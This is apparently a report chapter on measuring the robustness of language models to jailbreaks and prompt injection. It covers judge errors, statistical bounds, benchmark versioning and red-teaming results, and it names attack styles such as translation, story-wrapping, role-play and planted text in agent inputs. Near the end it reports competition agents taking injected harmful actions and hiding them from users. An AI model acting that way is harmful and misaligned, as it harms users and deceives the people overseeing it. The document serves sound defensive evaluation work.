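When an attacker model fails to do its job, a careless test can mistake the failure for robustness in the target. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded this kind of attacker failure in a small experiment with five harmful goals and three targets, making 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The attacker, a specially trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters, jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each.

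The attacker refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models, and its measured resistance is partly due to these refusals. The effect was probably small, because the average of 8.2 rounds per conversation implies about 41 rounds in total. Even without the refusals, one conversation per goal and target would have been too few to rank the three models.

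When the attacker is an ordinary chat model, its refusals can greatly inflate the target's robustness score. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Suppose 40% of attacks would succeed against a target if the attacker wrote them all. If it writes only 15% of them, the measured success rate is 6%, and the robustness score is 94% instead of 60%. Replacing an attacker with a more capable but more cautious model could therefore raise a target's score.

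Owiredu-Ashley also describes *attacker drift*. In early trials of 30 rounds, the attacker gradually strayed from its goal after about 15 rounds, then started thanking the target and copying its friendly tone. Reporting these trials as 30 rounds of attack would have overstated the pressure on the target roughly twofold. Testers can avoid both errors by counting the attacks that reached the target instead of the rounds planned, and by reading some of the later rounds.

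### When the judge is wrong

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 100 times each at an ordinary level of randomness. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a check that looks only for refusal phrases, 50% according to a model that judged the content of the answers, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. Some of the answers that the phrase check counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

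The disagreement was larger for attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across three models, these attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the phrase check and in 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the content judge. They ranked first of eight attacks by the phrase check and last by the content judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

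Changing how two attacks were run reversed their ranking, even though the same judge scored both. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded 32% of the time. But the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception had only one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The exact success rates are also uncertain, because the comparison used only 50 requests and no repeat runs.

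Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the bias. If α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes, then for one attempt per case:

expected measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its mistakes differ. The figures imply that it detects 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, which makes the second system look less safe when the two are equally safe. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

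False alarms distort the measured attack success rate more as models become more robust. If 1% of attacks succeed, and a grader detects 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 5.9%, of which about 5 percentage points are false alarms.

A judge can also have fairly high accuracy without detecting a single successful attack. Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judges on 330 responses that people had labelled, none of which contained an obvious refusal. About 22% of the responses were successful attacks. One judge detected none of these, yet its accuracy was 77.9%. Another detected 98.6% of them, but only 23.6% of the responses it flagged were successes. The method from StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark, detected 25.7% of the successes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge model and none with the more capable GPT-5.1. A tester who switched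 from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.1 would have seen every target's robustness score rise to 100%.

Huang and colleagues' judge was right 97.3% of the time on their own dataset, by their definition of success. All the responses it judged came from GPT-4o-mini, so the figure may not carry over to other models.

A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. The selection left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most ordinary test results, so this doesn't mean that judges are guessing on ordinary tests. But flagged responses determine an attack's success rate. On one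 small model, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, and the lowest after a rough correction for false alarms.

Adding judges has limited benefit because they share blind spots. In the audit, nearly unanimous panels were sometimes wrong. The results also depend on the panel and its voting rule. After Franco changed the panel, the number of confirmed jailbreaks fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5, apparently with no new attacks on either. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three models if one vote out of five is enough, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 is clearly the weakest if four votes are required.

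### Which published falls survive these checks?

The best evidence that scores fall as attackers get stronger comes from tests that changed only the attacker and didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fall from 79% to 31% in Kurakin and colleagues' test meets both conditions, and so does *Claudini*'s result on OpenAI's safeguard model. Most of the falls for image classifiers are also reliable, because an attack succeeds simply if the classifier gives the wrong label, and the limit on changes to the image is exact. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", only the corrected figures count as evidence.

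Nasr and colleagues' results also mostly hold up. Some of the original figures came from the developers' own tests, which may have used different cases, but that can't plausibly explain jumps from near zero to above 90%. The manual checks remove most of the doubt about the judge. CAISI's result is similarly reliable, because the agent stayed the same and the team had held back the test tasks.

The jumps that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for R2D2 and the larger Llama 2 may partly reflect changes in the test, although the old scores clearly understated how vulnerable both models were. Best-of-N results that rely only on an automated judge deserve more doubt than those Hughes and colleagues checked by hand.

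The gap that He and colleagues found between static and adaptive attack success rates could be much smaller than it looks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences with low static rates, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. But 50% of the 40 vulnerable cases in the adaptive tests is only 20 cases. If adaptive attacks broke none of the other 380 cases in the static tests, their success rate over the full set would be under 5%.

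## What can a test say about attackers it did not include?

A successful attack proves that a target can be broken, but a failed attack proves much less. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when a classifier without a mathematical guarantee survives a test, the most anyone can say is that a specific attack failed.

Even a successful attack proves a weakness only if people agree on what counts as success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after the model's launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A saved transcript could have settled the dispute if the two sides had agreed on a criterion beforehand.

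No number of transcripts of failed attacks can prove that every attack would fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its alignment tests in a note added six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Failed attacks still provide some evidence, but how much depends on what the tester can assume about the attackers the test did not include.

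### Zero successes in a thousand attempts

Suppose one source of attacks makes *n* independent attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 attempts the bound is 0.299%, so the tester can say that the true rate is probably below about 0.3%.

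When 1,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. Another 1,000 attempts at the same rate would therefore have a 95% chance of at least one success. So a test with no successful attacks can't rule out that the next attacker with the same budget will almost certainly get through.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts at that rate |
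|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a tester needs to make about 58,000 attempts, 58 times as many as the attacker, without a single success.

The attempts also have to be independent. A tester who makes 20 attempts on each of 50 requests makes 1,000 attempts but learns about only 50 requests. If every attempt fails, an attacker might still succeed within 20 attempts on up to 5.8% of similar requests.

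Some products now have measured rates in this range. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of the indirect prompt injections that OpenAI's automated attacker tried, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every case were equally hard to attack, a 0.21% success rate would give an attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The real chance on a typical case is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the easier cases.

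These bounds apply only to the source of attacks that produced the data. The three weaker attackers broke none of Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. If the scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound for these attackers is 3% of such scenarios, but the strongest attacker broke 13%.

One partial remedy is to hold back whole attackers from training, as well as test cases. For Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. The attackers in the multi-turn test were also held out and were quite different from the training ones, and Astra did better than earlier models against them too. This is better evidence about new attackers than OpenAI had for GPT-5.6, where one attacker wrote both the training attacks and most of the test attacks.

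But a few attackers are a tiny sample. If three held-out attackers all failed, the same formula with *n* = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of similar attackers that might succeed. That bound holds only if future attackers resemble the held-out ones, and people usually ask about future attackers because they may be different.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Counting successful attacks treats all refusals the same, whether the model had a one-in-ten chance of complying or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain.

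A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast estimates how the highest one grows as the number of queries grows.

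The tester first converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Finally, the tester fits a straight line to the ten points and extends it to rarer queries. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For one common family of distributions, the Gumbel type, the far tail approaches a straight line on this plot.

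A straight line here means that −ln *p* for the worst query in *n* falls as a power of *n*. Here is an invented case in which it halves with every tenfold increase:

| Worst query in | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 61% |

A tester who sent each of 100 queries once would probably see no failures. The forecast is that among 100,000 queries, at least one would cause a failure more often than not.

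Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote the queries. The method used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it gives the developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the highest ones, was too low in 72% of cases.

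Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecast was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The method's main assumption is that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only non-adaptive attackers, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. So the method can extend a test to more attempts by the same kind of attacker, but not to a better attacker. It also relies on only ten data points, and it fails if the test set is too small to reach the part of the tail where the trend is linear.

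Searching for failures with an optimised attack has nearly the opposite faults to forecasting them. The search may find a failure so rare that no ordinary user would ever encounter it, or it may get stuck and miss common ones. Developers have good reason to use forecasts for ordinary use and unskilled misuse, and adaptive attacks for skilled misuse.

### A guarantee for images

A mathematical proof can cover every attack that the threat model permits, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Later attackers can't lower a score that rests on such a proof. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, works on pictures as large as ImageNet's, unlike the provable defences of 2018.

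The method takes any classifier and builds a new one around it. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original classifier gives the top answer on a share *p*_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share *p*_B. The new classifier's answer then can't change if the attacker alters the image by less than a distance *R*:

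*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which range from 0 to 1.

If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) is −1.28, and *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced those shares. Moving the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the answers can't all change. After a shift of 0.5, the worst possible classifier still gives the top answer on 61% of copies. At 0.64 the share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also prove that a larger radius can't be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

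Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling, and the earlier bound for zero failures applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, *p*_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 at σ = 0.5. The bound is far more useful here than it was for attacks because the defender generates the noise, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the distribution the proof covers.

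The guarantee costs accuracy, and it covers only small changes. These are the approximate results on ImageNet, where each row uses the best noise level for that radius:

| Radius | Accuracy guaranteed under any attack | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Most of the image tests used a much looser limit of 8 steps on every colour value, which allows a distance of about 12 on a colour photograph 224 pixels square. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or sticks something on the object, unless the resulting change falls within the radius.

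### Why language has no equivalent of ε

Smoothing depends on a distance between inputs, and a small distance is meaningful for pictures because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack, so researchers limit the change to ensure the picture still shows a cat. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreaks. A model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and no natural limit on what to write.

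A tester can limit the attacks, for instance by allowing only a fixed number of extra words. But real attackers use role-play, long conversations and persuasion, so a proof that a model resists any 20 extra words would leave out most of what they do. Someone with a language model's weights can also retrain the model or delete parts of it. This works well for an attacker who only wants harmful information, though it would make no sense as an attack on an image classifier, which the attacker could simply train to be wrong.

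The paper, whose full title includes the claim that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", argues that language-model problems are harder than image problems to define, solve and evaluate. They are hard to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning, and hard to solve partly because a search over text has no smooth loss to follow. One less obvious evaluation problem arises when a defence filters the model's output with a classifier similar to the judge. The defence can get a near-perfect score by blocking exactly the answers the judge would have flagged, while harmful answers that both miss go uncounted.

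One objection to Rando and colleagues' view is that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than adversarial images, since a classifier has to recognise guacamole when, and only when, it is present, while a language model only has to never produce certain outputs. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so even a rule against certain outputs is hard to define and check. Another objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack but see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

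They say that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs, but the trained and automated attackers of 2026 have weakened that claim. Better attackers make evaluation easier, but evaluators still lack a definition of harm and a limit on the attacker's text. For that reason, the authors recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, formal problems. Work on real vulnerabilities, they say, can proceed without a formal problem if the danger is clear.

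### Guarantees from the design of the system

For prompt injection, a developer can avoid the problem by limiting what the agent does instead of what the attacker writes. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how the parts fit together.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email meeting notes to the client named in them. One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the client's address and send the email. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every tool call. Text planted in the notes can reach the second model but not the planner, so it can't add a step such as deleting files.

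Even with the two models separated, planted text could make the second model return the attacker's address. The plan would run exactly as written, but the email would go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these labels before allowing or denying each tool call. For example, a policy could block confidential notes from being sent to any address that came from an untrusted file.

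If the interpreter, the labels and the policy are all correct, this protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because it holds even when the second model is completely fooled. It doesn't guarantee that the second model's output is true, so an injection could still produce a false summary without causing a forbidden tool call. The design also doesn't stop jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's request. The planner writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds that some of the remaining features make a program hard to analyse before it runs, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

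The example also shows how the defense can make the system less useful. The policy blocks the client's address as well as the attacker's, because both come from the notes. The developer has to loosen the policy or ask the user to confirm, and a user who confirms dozens of such requests a day may stop reading them. The design can't handle a request such as "do whatever is on the list in this email", because the planner mustn't see the list. A claim about such a system should include the share of ordinary tasks it still completes, because a policy that denied everything would be perfectly secure but complete none of them.

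### Does it matter what a break costs?

Cryptographers deal with untested attackers in a third way, usually by claiming only that breaking a cipher would take more computing than anyone has. According to Nasr and colleagues, formal definitions of security cover all attackers within some computational limit, such as every algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial.

Cryptography offers far larger security margins than machine learning. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10¹⁹ years, and each extra bit doubles the time. In adversarial training of language models, Howe and colleagues found that doubling the defender's computing power less than doubled the computing power an attacker needed. Cryptographic claims rest on unproved assumptions, mainly that no much faster method exists. People trust them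 partly because experts have attacked the same precisely defined problem for decades without success. Failed attacks on a language model are weaker evidence, because the model may be only a few months old and people disagree about what counts as a break.

Nasr and colleagues take from this tradition the rule that an evaluator shouldn't restrict the attacker's computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence may legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it. But they argue that nobody should consider a defence secure in this way if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

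The difficulty with this rule is that it gives nearly every safeguard the same grade. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, and these ones extracted answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. If the only question is whether a system can be broken, the answer has always been yes. The institute therefore also reports how long its experts needed:

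| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Some within hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the new safeguards worked. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar jailbreaks.

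The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is real progress, but the four rows don't form a trend. Cyber and biological requests are different tests, and times can vary widely with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Each time in the table comes from a single team, and another team might have been much faster or slower.

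A model's general ability cannot replace a direct test of its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097, so one explains about a tenth of the variation in the other). This is another reason for caution about the forecast based on the capability gap.

The time an expert takes to break a system is also one-sided evidence. If an expert finds a jailbreak in 7 hours, the time needed is at most 7 hours for that expert, but there may be a 20-minute attack that the expert didn't think of. The measured time also applies only to the first person to find the jailbreak. The 10-minute break in the table used a weakness that was already public, so most of those 10 minutes went on finding and applying someone else's work. A jailbreak that took 7 hours to find could take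 others 10 minutes once somebody posts it, unless the developer fixes it first.

The amount of effort a defender puts into searching for attacks is even weaker evidence. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), or about 80 years on one chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, which suggests that a huge search by one kind of attacker puts no useful limit on what another kind can find.

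The two views mostly answer different questions. Carlini and colleagues distinguish studying robustness to defend against a real adversary from studying it to measure progress in machine learning. For a paper that proposes a new defence, Nasr and colleagues' rule seems right, because readers want to know whether to build on the idea, and testing with a small budget can make a worthless one look good. For a company choosing between two products, or a government deciding whether a safeguard delays attackers long enough, it is useless to know only that a defence can be broken, and the difference between $300 and more than $14,000 in FAR.AI's tests matters a lot. Testers can serve both groups by publishing the success rate at several budgets, up to the largest they can afford, and stating that limit.

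### How to word a claim

No test can support a claim about every attacker, such as "Our assistant blocks 100% of prompt injections." A claim that a test can support specifies the attacker, what the attacker could see and change, how many attempts it had, who or what judged success, the version of the target and its safeguards, and the date of the test. Readers need the date to know which attackers existed at the time. The next section discusses when such a claim should expire.

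Here is a model sentence for an invented product:

> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, we tested Assistant 3.1 on 100 randomly chosen email tasks with the normal filters on. An automated attacker running on Model X made up to 200 successive attempts on each task. The attacker could see the assistant's replies and tool calls but not its weights or reasoning. A program that checked the tool calls recorded no successes, so with 95% confidence this attacker would succeed on fewer than 3% of such tasks with up to 200 attempts per task. We did not test human attackers or attackers who know how the filters work.

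## How should attack suites be versioned and re-run?

Testers should give every attack suite a version number and run at least one old target on each new version. Without that overlap, nobody can tell whether a score changed because of the target or the suite.

### Two versions and two targets

Suppose a developer tests its old assistant on version 1 of a suite and measures an ASR of 8%. A year later it tests its new assistant on version 2, which has stronger attacks, and measures 19%. Anyone comparing the two figures would conclude that the assistant got worse. The developer then runs the two missing tests:

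| Target | ASR on suite v1 | ASR on suite v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 8% | 41% |
| New assistant | 2% | 19% |

The new assistant does better on both versions of the suite, and with 200 cases in each cell, both improvements would be larger than chance normally produces. The rise from 8% to 19% reflects the combined effect of a better assistant and a harder suite.

The new assistant cuts successful attacks by three quarters on v1 but only by about half on v2, possibly because the developer trained it on attacks like those in v1. The v2 column is therefore the better measure of progress against current attackers. A developer limited to one extra test should run the old assistant on v2.

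### MLCommons from v0.5 to v1.1

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, is a well-documented example of a suite with numbered versions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its history and first complete results.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2025 | Tested each request with and without a jailbreak, and introduced the Resilience Gap |
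| 0.7 | February 2026 | Classified attacks by how they work, but published no new scores |
| 1.0 | October 2026 | Ran the whole process, with written rules for choosing targets and requests, and a judge checked against human labels |
| 1.1 | Planned | More human labels, a new judge, requests from a private set and more attacks |

The Resilience Gap is the drop in the share of safe responses when the tester adds a jailbreak to the same requests:

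Resilience Gap = share safe without attack − share safe under attack

Version 1.0 used 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and eight models with public weights. It implemented twelve published attacks and reported results for eleven, because the judge couldn't handle the twelfth. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

The gap measures how much the attacks changed the unsafe rate, so two categories can have very different gaps and still be about equally unsafe under attack. Requests about violent crime had a gap of 15.11 points and requests for sexual content had a gap of −2.64, but their unsafe rates under attack were 16.67% and 17.67%. The models had refused nearly all the plain requests about violent crime, so the attacks had more refusals to overcome. A buyer should look at the rate under attack as well as the gap.

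The 18.65% is also an average over attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, so an attacker who used only those would succeed nearly twice as often as the average. An attacker who could try all eleven attacks on each request would succeed at least that often, and probably more.

Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models, compared with 7.57 in v1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as a large improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in v1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, so the lower overall gap may come mostly from the five larger models, though three models are too few to settle this.

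Three of those larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreak and refused, or failed to understand the disguised request. The judge may also have failed to decode some harmful answers. Only the first of these is real robustness, and the v1.0 results don't show which occurred.

The next version number could also mislead people, because going from 1.0 to 1.1 suggests a minor update. The planned changes affect the requests, the attacks and the judge, so the scores won't be comparable. MLCommons could fix this with little effort by running some of the v1.0 models on v1.1, since all eight have public weights.

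The benchmark's grades need the same care, because all but the top one depend on the target's unsafe rate divided by a reference model's. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. A target with a 12% unsafe rate gets "Good" if the reference model's rate is 10%, because the ratio is 1.2. If a later version used a reference model with a 5% rate, the ratio would be 2.4 and the same target would drop to "Fair".

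### Judge errors in v1.0

MLCommons checked its automated judge against 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that these error rates are well above their target and say the rates of unsafe responses shouldn't be treated as precise.

Nobody can use these published error rates to correct the published scores, because the rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the overall rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have made far fewer of these errors on the benchmark's own responses, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals.

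Nine human reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on which were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but only one reviewer labelled each of the other responses. The labelled set has no responses to two of the attacks, because MLCommons added them later. A new version should include a labelled sample of responses to every new attack.

### Models that helped to build the attacks

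MLCommons doesn't score a model that was used to write the attacks or choose their settings, because the attacks would be optimised partly against that model and not against its competitors.

Version 1.0 broke this rule once. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and a compressed version of the same model was among the eight targets under a slightly different name. The team noticed only after running the tests. If *R* is that target's unsafe rate across all eleven attacks, removing the affected attack could lower it by at most (1 − *R*)/10. For an *R* of 40%, that is 6 percentage points. Maple and colleagues calculate that the target's grade would not change.

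That limit covers only the one attack, but the same Qwen model was also one of three that MLCommons used to choose the attacks' settings, which could have made several of them more effective against it. For v1.1, MLCommons plans to check targets against a recorded list of the models used in attacks and judges, matching models by underlying weights instead of product names.

The rule makes rankings fairer, but it means no target faces an attack optimised against it. The benchmark is therefore a static test for every model it scores properly.

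### How other projects add newer attacks

As Liu and colleagues noted, RobustBench lists each image classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any valid attack has found. Readers can use the AutoAttack figure to compare models, and the best known figure gives the current upper bound on each model's robustness.

The best known figure is needed because a fixed suite can rank defences in the wrong order. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, calls RobustBench a living leaderboard with a fixed attack suite and notes that new attacks can reverse its rankings. One later attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. But the best known figure isn't a fair basis for ranking either, since a famous defence attracts more attackers than an obscure one.

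CAISI staff spent several days extending an existing suite, AgentDojo. They fixed bugs in its scenarios and added new goals for the attacker, such as running a malicious program, copying a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently carried out the new instructions. CAISI published the improved code so other testers can use it.

Extensions like this are useful, but adding goals changes the average score even if the agent behaves as before. A bug fix can also change it. Results on the extended AgentDojo therefore need a different version label from results on the original. Testers should also publish the success rate for each goal so that readers can compare results on the goals that both versions share.

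Writing code for each new attack used to be slow. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) automated much of this work. One AI agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system turned 30 papers, including eight with no official code, into working attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each.

The average success rate of the reproduced attacks differed from that of the originals by only 0.26 percentage points. Individual attacks varied more, from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, with an average absolute error of 5.7 points. The procedure also slightly favours high results, because an attack got an extra round of repairs only if it fell more than 10 points short. Testers should therefore check each reproduced attack before adding it to a suite.

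Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. This removes two common reasons why published success rates aren't comparable. But each attack kept the settings from its original paper instead of being tuned to the new target, so getting published attacks quickly still doesn't replace adaptive testing. For models with public weights, automated attack research like that in *Claudini* could provide adaptive testing.

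### A competition as a source of new attacks

People can also supply new attacks. The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt-injection competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, hid it from the user in its final answer.

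Every model failed at least some of the time. The organisers later replayed a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others:

| Model | Success rate of competition attempts | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

The columns measure different things, because every replayed attack had worked on at least one model. The first column also counts attempts rather than scenarios. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic proposed the competition and its own model won, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

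Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this pattern.

A suite's scores depend on which models its attacks came from. Opus 4.5 would get a perfect score on a suite whose attacks came only from Qwen3 VL. If the next version included more attacks from strong models, every target's score would probably fall. Testers should record the source of each attack and either keep the mix similar between versions or report results for each source separately.

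Replayed attacks also don't always work again on the model they originally broke. For the more robust models, at least half worked again. Suppose 100 attacks each worked once on a target, and 60 work when replayed on it. A tester who replayed them only on the new version and got 60 successes might think the developer had fixed 40 weaknesses, when nothing had changed. The tester has to replay the attacks on the old version too, preferably several times. Dziemian and colleagues ran each replay only once because more would have been impractical.

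The paper says the organisers will "endeavor" to update the benchmark every quarter, while Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes quarterly updates as planned. Each new round will have new scenarios, so its success rates can't be compared with the previous round's unless some models are tested on both sets.

### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

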